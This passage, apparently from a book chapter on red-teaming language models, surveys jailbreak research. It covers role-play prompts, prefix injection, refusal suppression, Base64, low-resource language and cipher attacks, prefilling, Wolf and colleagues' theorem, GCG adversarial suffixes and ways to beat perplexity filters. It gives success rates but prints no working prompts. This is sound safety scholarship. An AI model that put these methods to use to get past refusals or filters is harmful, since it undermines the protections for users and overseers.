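By 8 April, less than four weeks after the release, Metz had reported two jailbreaks, TranslatorBot and the evil confidant, that worked at least sometimes on GPT-4. Both were role-plays, like the "opposite mode" in the system card, so OpenAI knew about the general technique when it released the model. It had trained GPT-4 to resist many particular examples, but users found wordings that the training hadn't covered.

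The training seems to have helped much less against jailbreaks than against plain requests. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, jailbreaks in the categories the models normally refused succeeded only about a fifth less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, compared with the 82% reduction OpenAI reported for plain requests. The two tests used different questions and graders, so the exact size of the gap means little, but one would expect a gap in this direction if most of the training examples were direct requests.

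Users continued to find weaknesses after that spring. A later revision of the system card credits Shane Jones, a software engineer, with publicly pointing out that GPT-4 would sometimes accept a request in Morse code that it refused in English, and pass it to the image generator DALL-E 3.

### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023 the organisers of DEF CON, a hacker conference, invited attendees to attack several companies' language models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls this the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever held. It resembled the "democratized red teaming" that Greg Brockman had mentioned in the spring, but the participants had come to find faults and the organisers could collect what they found.

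According to Feffer and colleagues, participants in the Anthropic and DEF CON crowd exercises spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and visitors at the live DEF CON event could complete only one. They used the models through a chat interface. Walker had spent an hour and a half on one DAN prompt, longer than a DEF CON visitor had. Under this kind of limit, people tend to choose the harms that are easiest to provoke, and those that take patience may go untested.

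### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose testers did everything right and found nothing. The result would still leave room for many failures, and a short calculation shows how many. Let $p$ be the share of prompts, in some very large pool, that get a harmful answer. If the testers draw $n$ prompts independently and at random from the pool, the chance that none of them gets a harmful answer is $(1-p)^n$. A high $p$ would make a clean result very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%:

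$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 10,000 tests and no failures, the bound is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the testers can't tell from these results. If users then send 100 million similar prompts, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 30,000 harmful answers. To lower the bound to 1 in 100 million, the testers would need about 300 million tests with no failures.

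The calculation holds only for independent tests, and real ones often overlap. A developer learns much less from a thousand insults built on one template, or a thousand questions about being invisible, than from a thousand separate ideas. The 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models were therefore equivalent to fewer than 38,961 independent tests, though it's hard to say how many fewer.

It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the testers, which is the weaker assumption. Perez and colleagues noted that a clean result is evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases", and an attacker changes that distribution on purpose. Suppose a disguise always works but accounts for only one in a million of the prompts in the testers' pool. Ten thousand tests have about a 1% chance of including it, so the result will almost certainly be clean, and the bound of 3 in 10,000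 will be true of the pool. If someone then posts the disguise on Reddit and it makes up one in a thousand of the next 100 million prompts, it will produce 100,000 harmful answers, more than three times what the bound seemed to allow.

Real attackers routinely read the refusal and change the wording, as DAN's users did from one version to the next, and they share what works. They can also invent methods after the testing has ended, or reuse an attack that worked on another model. Perez and colleagues add that an attacker needs only one success, while the developer has to defend against every possible attack.

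Developers have some advantages too. They can test without the rate limits that slow down customers, and they can use the model's weights and training data to guide the search. They also know details that outsiders don't. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training data from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. Secrecy is a limited defence, though, because attacks developed on one model can work on another. Developers' best advantage is that they test first and can repair faults before anyone else sees them, though only the faults their testers find.

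### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and required federal agencies to write guidelines for it. Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the term was too vague to base policy on. They examined six red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4, Gopher and Anthropic's models and the one at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises differed in who did the testing, what they looked for, how long they had and what the organisers published. Only half led to published examples of specific harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost.

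All six tests found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues saw a conflict of interest, because employees may never recommend blocking their company's product, and outside testers who might recommend it usually have no power to enforce it. The tests weren't necessarily for show, since a company may respond to a bad result by changing the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. But companies often gave few details of such changes, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether they had worked.

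Feffer and colleagues applied the phrase "security theater" only to using red-teaming as an answer to every worry about safety. They thought red-teaming itself was valuable, and noted that in all six cases it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

Practitioners mostly defend red-teaming as a way to find faults, and don't claim it can certify that there are none. Perez and colleagues warned against seeing their method as exhaustive, and OpenAI wrote that its experts' work was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". OpenAI also said it was looking for clearer terminology, partly to avoid "false assurances". *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, accepts that some scepticism is healthy and describes red-teaming as imitating real attacks on whole products, which goes beyond what a benchmark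 for the model alone can cover.

This is a good defence of red-teaming, but if a red team can only find faults, a regulator learns very little about how many remain from a company's statement that it has red-teamed its model. Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions to answer for every exercise, such as which version the testers had, how much time and computing power they could use, and who was responsible for the repairs. They also wanted reports to name the important risks that nobody had tested. OpenAI did some of this in the GPT-4 card. It excluded image inputs and custom fine-tuning from the card's scope, and warned that it had designed and tested the safeguards mainly in English. By early 2024 researchers had published attacks that used ciphers and languages with little training data.

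## Why safety training fails: the 2023 explanation and its tests

Ciphers and little-used languages interested researchers partly because they could test a theory that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, of UC Berkeley, published in July 2023. *Jailbroken* named two weaknesses in safety training, "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalization", and most later explanations build on it. Since a correct explanation should predict which prompts will work, the three researchers designed new attacks around each weakness.

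### Competing objectives

Chat models are trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals seldom conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can make them conflict by writing a prompt that includes a harmless instruction the model would break by refusing, or one that makes a refusal a very unlikely continuation of the text.

In prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a phrase of cheerful agreement and then asks the forbidden question. The model writes the phrase because it is harmless, and training has penalised the model for rejecting harmless instructions. In the web text used for pretraining, people who agree eagerly rarely refuse in the next sentence, so the most probable continuation is an answer. When the researchers changed the phrase to "Hello!", which could just as easily introduce a refusal, GPT-4 answered two of the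 32 harmful requests, down from seven.

In refusal suppression, the user sets style rules that forbid apologies, disclaimers and the words that refusals usually contain. GPT-4 answered eight of the 32 requests under these rules, and none when the researchers reversed them and encouraged it to apologise. DAN combined the two methods by giving the model a long list of instructions for playing the character and requiring a label at the start of each answer.

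### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to read inputs that its safety training never included and answer them without the usual refusal. The researchers' main example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read Base64 because it is common on the web, but the contractors who write and rank examples for safety training are unlikely to use it.

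When the question was in Base64 and the prompt asked for a reply in Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 12. Encoding only the question worked on three requests for GPT-4 and none for Claude, and encoding only the answer worked on two for GPT-4 and one for Claude. The combination was therefore much more effective than either half alone. The researchers considered the encoded question the more important half, but these counts are too small to settle that. They thought the encoded reply helped because a model's decision to refuse depends partly on what it has already written, as in prefix injection.

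Many other disguises work the same way. An attacker can remove the vowels from a request, split a sensitive word into pieces, hide the request among unrelated tasks or ask for the answer in a data format.

### Attacks on requests the developers had already tested

The researchers compared 30 prompts, including a control that sent the request unchanged and four popular jailbreaks from Alex Albert's website. They ran the tests in late April and early May 2023, with the temperature set to zero to reduce random variation. The attacker could only send user messages, except in one comparison that changed the system prompt.

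Their first set had 32 requests from the developers' own red-teaming: all 16 harmful examples in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 16 requests adapted from attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers. For the second set, GPT-4 wrote 500 harmful requests. The researchers removed near-duplicates and any that GPT-4 or Claude answered without a jailbreak, which left 317. They didn't look at this set until they had collected the data, so they couldn't have fitted the attacks to it.

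They labelled every reply by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the reply was harmful and on topic, whether or not it was accurate. The other labels were for refusals and unclear replies, such as bath bomb instructions in answer to a question about bombs. The table gives success rates on the first set, where each request accounts for about three percentage points.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
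|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 | 0% | 56% | 66% |
| The same, with rules about style | 3% | 69% | 84% |
| The same, with a request for website content | 3% | 94% | 81% |
| AIM, a role-play from Albert's website | 97% | 75% | 0% |
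| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI and Anthropic had used requests like these to guide safety training, and when the 32 requests were asked plainly, GPT-4 refused 30 and Claude refused them all. Yet for each model and each request, at least one attack produced a harmful answer, because the developers had tested the right subjects in too few forms.

On the 317 new requests, the combination with website content succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude. At least one of the three best attacks worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. These figures measure the success of an attacker who can keep trying, so they are weak evidence of how often a single prompt from an ordinary user would succeed.

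Claude's results also suggest that training against a particular technique can block it and still leave the model open to others. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Three of the four prompts from Albert's website never worked on it, and the fourth worked on three requests. Under two of these role-plays, Claude even failed to answer a harmless question about unicorns. But the same model answered most of the requests when the researchers combined Base64 with rules about its reply.

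The researchers could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their training data private. The comparisons with "Hello!" and with the reversed rules are good evidence for competing objectives, since they change little except the supposed cause. The most successful prompts reveal less about causes because they exploit both weaknesses at once.

### Must a safeguard be as capable as the model?

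*Jailbroken* argues that larger models and more data won't remove either weakness. Conflict between objectives is part of the training method, since the penalty on drift in OpenAI's formula for InstructGPT limits how far safety training can move the model. Mismatched generalization may get worse as models grow. GPT-3.5 gave unclear replies to 91% of the Base64 prompts because it couldn't read them, which protected it from the attack. GPT-4 could read the prompts and answered a third of them.

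The researchers therefore concluded that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement they called "safety-capability parity". If the bookseller's chat model can decode Base64 but its input and output classifiers can't, a reader can get the question about the murderer past the input classifier by encoding it. If the reply is also in Base64, neither the output classifier nor a human reviewer without a decoder can recognise the name.

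Attackers can also use the model itself to help disguise a request. In one attack, GPT-4 picked out the words in a request that a filter would probably flag, so that the researchers could split them up. In another, the researchers asked the target model to rewrite the request in a form it could still understand. Claude sometimes chose Base64, and GPT-4 came up with Spanish with some letters replaced by numbers and symbols.

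The case for parity is strong when a safeguard has to understand everything the model understands, but a simpler safeguard could block whatever it can't read. The bookseller would lose very little by rejecting Base64, though a company whose customers are programmers might lose a lot. Developers who put classifiers around their models face the same choice.

### Languages with little training data

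If safety training fails on unfamiliar forms of text, it should also fail in languages that appear often enough in pretraining for the model to understand but rarely or never in safety training. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested this in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, using 520 harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection. They translated each instruction into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 without adding role-play or any other jailbreak, and translated the replies back into English.

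| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of instructions that succeeded in at least one of these four low-resource languages. The comparable figures for the other groups of four are 22% for Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew, and 11% for Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi. Translation into Zulu alone succeeded about half the time, compared with 1% of the time for English.

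The unclear replies show that an attack works only if the model understands the language well enough to help but not well enough to refuse. GPT-4 hardly ever refused in Hmong, but it often just translated the instruction or identified the language. Elsewhere it misread a request for a hacking "script" as one for a play. Even when an attack worked, Yong and colleagues found the answers less detailed than those AIM obtained in English.

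They also retested three of the attacks from *Jailbroken*. Base64 now worked on only one of the 520 instructions, prefix injection on 2.5% and refusal suppression on 11.9%. The requests differ from those in the earlier study, but a drop this large suggests that OpenAI had since trained or filtered against Base64, which it had not done for Zulu.

Plain translation has since stopped working well, according to *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026). Spreading the request over a conversation worked better, with success rates from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and from 21.8% to 58.2% in Zulu, depending on the model. The Zulu rates were lower partly because of poor machine translation, and human translators raised the success rate by 30.6%. A tester who relies on machine translation may therefore mistake a bad translation for an effective safeguard. The models tested,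 including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, were already old by 2026, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

### Ciphers, and a "cipher" that wasn't one

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested the same idea with codes. In the system prompt, they told the model that it was an expert in a cipher, explained the cipher and gave three examples of harmful questions and answers written in it. They then sent an encoded request and decoded the reply. They used 199 requests in each of 11 subject areas, in English and Chinese, and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

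The more capable model was again more vulnerable. GPT-3.5 couldn't hold a conversation in Morse code or the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to English requests about crime 55.3% of the time in Morse code and 73.4% in the Caesar cipher. With text written as ASCII codes, the numbers computers use for letters, the average rate of unsafe answers across all subjects was 72.1% for GPT-4 and 23.7% for GPT-3.5. The researchers also invented a random alphabet, which couldn't have appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data, and it didn't work even with more than ten examples.

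These results fit mismatched generalization, but the harmful examples in the prompt could have caused much of the effect. Yuan and colleagues checked by replacing them with harmless ones. The share of unsafe answers to the crime requests fell from 68.3% to 2.0% for ASCII, from 73.4% to 25.6% for the Caesar cipher and from 55.3% to 39.7% for Morse. The harmful examples therefore caused nearly all of the effect for ASCII, but the Caesar and Morse rates that remained are the best evidence in the paper that a cipher can bypass refusals without harmful examples to copy.

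Unfamiliar text can't explain the results of a further experiment, "SelfCipher". The researchers told GPT-4 that it would be communicating in "Cipher Code" but wrote everything, including the harmful examples, in plain English, which safety training covers. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of the crime requests. The rate was 1.0% when they replaced "Cipher Code" with "English", and the same when they kept the examples but dropped the instructions. The researchers suggested that models have a secret cipher of their own. A simpler possibility is that the instructions worked as a role-play, like those on Reddit.

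Claude 2 is another counterexample. It gave sensible replies in ASCII 96% of the time and no unsafe ones, so a model that can read a code can also refuse harmful requests written in it. Anthropic may have trained Claude 2 on encoded requests, or the model's refusals may have generalised further than GPT-4's.

### A combined attack in 2026

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), of Aladdin Security, revisited the idea that simple attacks are more effective together in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They attacked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b by combining a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert persona and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. OpenAI had trained the model to give system instructions priority over the user's and to reason about safety before answering, two methods that GPT-4 lacked in 2023.

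Shida and colleagues reported that the success rate rose from 14.3% for the table alone to 71.4% for all three elements. These are one and five out of seven categories of harm. Each category had ten prompts, and they didn't report how many had to succeed for the category to count. The table and the confidence rating also succeeded in five categories without the persona. They attributed the increase to an overload of the model's "cognitive resources", which they didn't measure. The experiment is some evidence that combinations still matter for a newer model, but it is too small to show how much they matter or to distinguish between the two weaknesses.

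### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Researchers still disagree about how complete the 2023 explanation is. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) wrote that the reasons for these failures "remain insufficiently understood". They added a third weakness, lack of robustness, in which safety training covers a harmful subject but may include too few examples to stop the model from answering when the input changes slightly.

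In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time on its own, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already taught the model how to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve almost all of its effect by changing the opening words.

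To find out whether it had done so, the researchers compared the predictions of the two versions at each position $k$ of a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. $D_k$ is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, $D_k$ was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained version predicted the next tokens much as the version without safety training did.

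Qi and colleagues traced this to the training examples. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies. Once these reliably begin with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

An attacker who controls the software can exploit this by prefilling the reply, which means writing its first tokens. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate against Llama 2 from near zero to 42.1%, and prefilling 40 tokens raised it to 57.0%. Prefix injection gets a similar effect by instructing the model to write the opening itself. Computed strings of characters exploit the same weakness by making an agreeable opening more probable.

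The researchers then tested the explanation more directly by trying to fix the fault. They trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests with artificial replies, half of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They also included ordinary instructions, which helped preserve the model's other abilities. After this training, prefilling five tokens worked 2.8% of the time and prefilling 40 worked 4.5%. The success rate of attacks that only vary the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The rate for computed strings fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, so shallow training seems to be only part of the reason they work. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

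Later work supports and refines this diagnosis. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that introducing training examples in stages suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 by 2.7 times as much as a standard method did, and that the resulting models resisted prefilling better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity still differs between harmful and harmless answers far into the text. This difference is clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model may therefore have the information needed for a late refusal but not use it.

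### A theorem about prompts

Three months before *Jailbroken*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, some prompt can always bring back a behaviour that training makes rare but doesn't eliminate.

They describe the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

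$\mathbb{P}_-$ behaves badly, $\mathbb{P}_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone has entered a prompt. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. Suppose an attacker's prompt $s$ consists of $n$ sentences typical of the bad source. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues from the bad source become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

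If each sentence raises the logarithm of the second fraction by at least $\beta$ on average, the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and eventually the bad source dominates. Behaviour is scored from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and $\gamma$ is a negative number that the bad source's average score never exceeds. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model's average below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any margin $\epsilon$ above zero, with a length in sentences of

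$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is two in a billion, $\beta$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. These values are within or near the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Training that made the bad source a million times rarer would add only about 1.4 sentences.

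The proof's relevance to real systems depends on its assumptions, one of which is that the bad source stays bad after every possible prompt. A language model gives some probability to almost any sentence, but this doesn't guarantee that it contains a source that stays harmful. For example, the model that Qi and colleagues retrained can start a harmful answer and then turn back to a refusal. Popular summaries of the theorem omit this condition and claim that some prompt can elicit any behaviour with nonzero probability.

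The two sources must also remain distinguishable however long the text gets. If the good source began to imitate the attacker's sentences, each further sentence would shift the odds less. The researchers couldn't separate the sources inside a real model, so they used Llama 2 13B Chat as a substitute for the good source and a copy trained to be disagreeable for the bad one. The gap between them persisted over the lengths tested. When the researchers fed the chat model sentences from the disagreeable copy, its behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the estimate from their formula. A standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

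This is encouraging for the theory, but the researchers' two examples, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, are easy cases because a few sentences can establish either attitude. The score also measures attitude rather than competence. A prompt that makes a model willing to discuss a weapon doesn't make it able to give correct instructions.

The theorem also assumes fixed weights and no outside safeguard that can withhold a reply, so it doesn't apply to classifiers that block every bad reply, or to account monitoring. It still holds if the developer generates several replies and shows the best one, in which case the attacker needs only a slightly longer prompt. A limit on prompt length would in principle protect a model, but if three sentences are enough for an attack, a chatbot with a low enough limit wouldn't be useful.

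Finally, the attacker has to find the prompt. Wolf and colleagues generated theirs with the disagreeable copy, which they could train because Meta had released the weights. A user of GPT-4 or Claude had no such copy, so they had to find the sentences by hand, or search for them on an open model and hope they also worked on the target.

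## Computed attack strings: gradient search from July 2023

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that found short strings of text which made small open models answer forbidden requests. The attacker pastes the string, called an adversarial suffix, after the request. Many of these suffixes also worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most look like gibberish, and nobody would think of one by hand.

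An optimisation program now generated the jailbreak. On the project's web page, Zou and colleagues contrasted this with hand-written jailbreaks, which take a lot of work and are often easy for developers to patch. If a developer blocks one suffix, the attacker can run the program again to get another.

A month earlier, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) had reported that the best existing searches of this kind couldn't break safety-trained text models. The searches also failed in test cases where the researchers knew that a successful input existed. The researchers concluded that the methods were too weak to distinguish a robust model from a fragile one, and predicted that better methods would succeed.

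### What the search minimises

The attacker first chooses an agreeable opening for the reply. For the bookseller's assistant, it might be "Sure, here is who committed the murder". For a request $x$, a suffix $s$ and an opening $y$ of $H$ tokens, the program looks for the suffix that minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_{<i})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the opening, given everything before it.

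Suppose the opening has ten tokens and the model initially gives each a probability of 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 23.0, and the probability of the whole opening is one in ten billion. If a suffix raises each token's probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 2.2 and the probability of the opening rises to about 11% when the software samples tokens at random. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the model would write the whole opening every time.

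The loss covers only the opening because the model usually continues the answer consistently with how it began. Prefix injection relies on the same tendency, but it asks for the opening in plain words, and a model can learn to refuse such a request. Zou and colleagues could have targeted a complete harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and a suffix computed for one exact text might not help with other requests. Targeting only the word "Sure" would have been too loose, because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject to a joke, so they used openings that repeated the request.

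### How the search works

Gradients show how to adjust a number slightly to improve a result, but the program can only change a token by swapping it for another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single swaps, too many to test at every step. Zou and colleagues' method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to decide which swaps are worth testing.

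The program starts with an arbitrary string, such as a row of exclamation marks. It represents the token at each position as a list with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the current token and 0 for the rest. The gradient of the loss with respect to these lists estimates, for every position at once, how much each possible replacement would lower the loss. The program then shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, giving 5,120 possible swaps across the suffix.

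These estimates are rough because gradients are accurate only for small changes, and a swap is a large one. The program picks 512 of the shortlisted swaps at random, runs the model to measure the true loss for each, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. It then repeats the process with new gradients. In most of the experiments, Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 trial suffixes.

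An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way, but at each step it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. GCG tests the same number of replacements but spreads them over all the positions, and this had a large effect on the results.

To get a suffix that works on many requests and models, the program adds up the losses:

$$\min_s \sum_{m} \sum_{j} -\log p_m(y_j \mid x_j, s)$$

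Here $m$ runs over the models and $j$ over the requests, and request $j$ has its own opening $y_j$. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests. They started with one and added the next only when the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all 25. The models had to split text into tokens the same way so that the program could add their gradients.

### Results on open models

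To test the method, Zou and colleagues compiled AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly. Their white-box targets were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, an open model trained on ChatGPT's replies. Yong and colleagues later translated AdvBench into Zulu and other languages.

| Target and method | Exact harmful string | One suffix per request | One suffix for 25 requests | The same suffix on 100 new requests |
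|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna, GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama 2, GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The last column is the most important because the program did not use these requests to compute the suffix. A single suffix got both models to comply with most of them, which makes it a universal jailbreak by most definitions.

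On Llama 2, a suffix computed to work for 25 requests did much better than suffixes computed for a single request, the opposite of what one would expect. This may have been luck, since the figure comes from one suffix. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated this part of the experiment with three suffixes for each model. Its results for Vicuna closely matched the original ones, but those for Llama 2 differed more and varied widely from one suffix to another.

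### Transfer to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude

For the black-box tests, Zou and colleagues computed two suffixes using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third using these two models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open model. They tested the suffixes on 388 new requests.

| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
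| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better Vicuna suffix | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the above suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

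In the last row, a request counts as unlocked if at least one of the attempts worked. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the OpenAI models, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The results for Google's PaLM 2 aren't directly comparable with the others because the researchers checked eight sampled replies per prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the long string and replied with a request for clarification.

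The success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the loss on the open models kept dropping slowly. The later steps were probably overfitting the suffix to Vicuna and Guanaco.

One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording by hand each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, for example by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, and nearly all of them then worked. Claude 2 answered at least one request after the researchers had it play a word game that replaced the sensitive terms.

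Zou and colleagues offered two explanations for the weak results on Claude. The first was that Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies and was therefore partly a copy of ChatGPT. Work on image classifiers had long shown that attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. The second was that Claude's chat interface, though not its API, seemed to have a filter that rejected some prompts before they reached the model.

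Vicuna's similarity to ChatGPT can't explain why Claude 2 resisted the suffixes so much better than Claude 1, since neither was the source of Vicuna's training data. Zou and colleagues suggested a direct test: train an open model on Claude's replies and see whether suffixes computed on it work better on Claude. They found that suffixes from Llama models trained on Claude's replies had the highest average success rate across a group of closed models, but that average doesn't show whether Claude became easier to attack.

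According to Zou and colleagues, safety training until then had concentrated on people trying to trick the model in ordinary language. This helps explain why earlier testing had missed these attacks. OpenAI's experts and Anthropic's crowdworkers were unlikely to type a successful suffix by chance, however long they tried. But developers have their own models' weights, so from July 2023 they could run the search before release without relying on transfer.

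The researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the method the week they published it, and withheld some of the suffixes. Cade Metz (2023), in *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots*, reported in The New York Times that the companies could block the strings they had been shown. But Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the paper, said "There is no obvious solution," because anyone could quickly generate more. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer".

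Their pessimism came partly from image recognition, where researchers had spent nearly a decade on similar attacks. Zou and colleagues wrote that developers almost never used the best defences from that field, which were slow, made the models less accurate and stopped only a narrow range of attacks. In *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, the Center for AI Safety told decision makers not to assume that anyone could reliably protect AI systems from their users. The center employed some of the paper's authors, so this wasn't an independent assessment.

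### Perplexity filters

The suffixes had an obvious weakness, which was that they didn't look like language. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposed a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

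If the model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. For gibberish it may be in the thousands.

An attacker can hide a suffix from this filter by adding ordinary text. Suppose a prompt has 80 tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 69, because the formula averages the logarithms. The filter can prevent this by measuring short stretches of the prompt separately. A stretch containing only the suffix would have a perplexity of about 10,000.

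In Google's tests, the filter caught unreadable attack strings extremely well but did poorly against readable ones (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

Attackers can compute readable suffixes too. *AutoDAN* (2023) describes a gradient search that favours tokens that both lower the loss and are probable as ordinary text. (Another method with the same name uses a genetic algorithm.) The resulting suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal user prompts. A perplexity filter would have to block more than 90% of normal prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%.

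*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found the same weakness in published filters that measure the whole prompt, using other suffixes that read like normal instructions. It suggests that measuring only the suffix would partly fix this. But a filter would first have to find where the suffix begins.

### Randomised copies of the prompt

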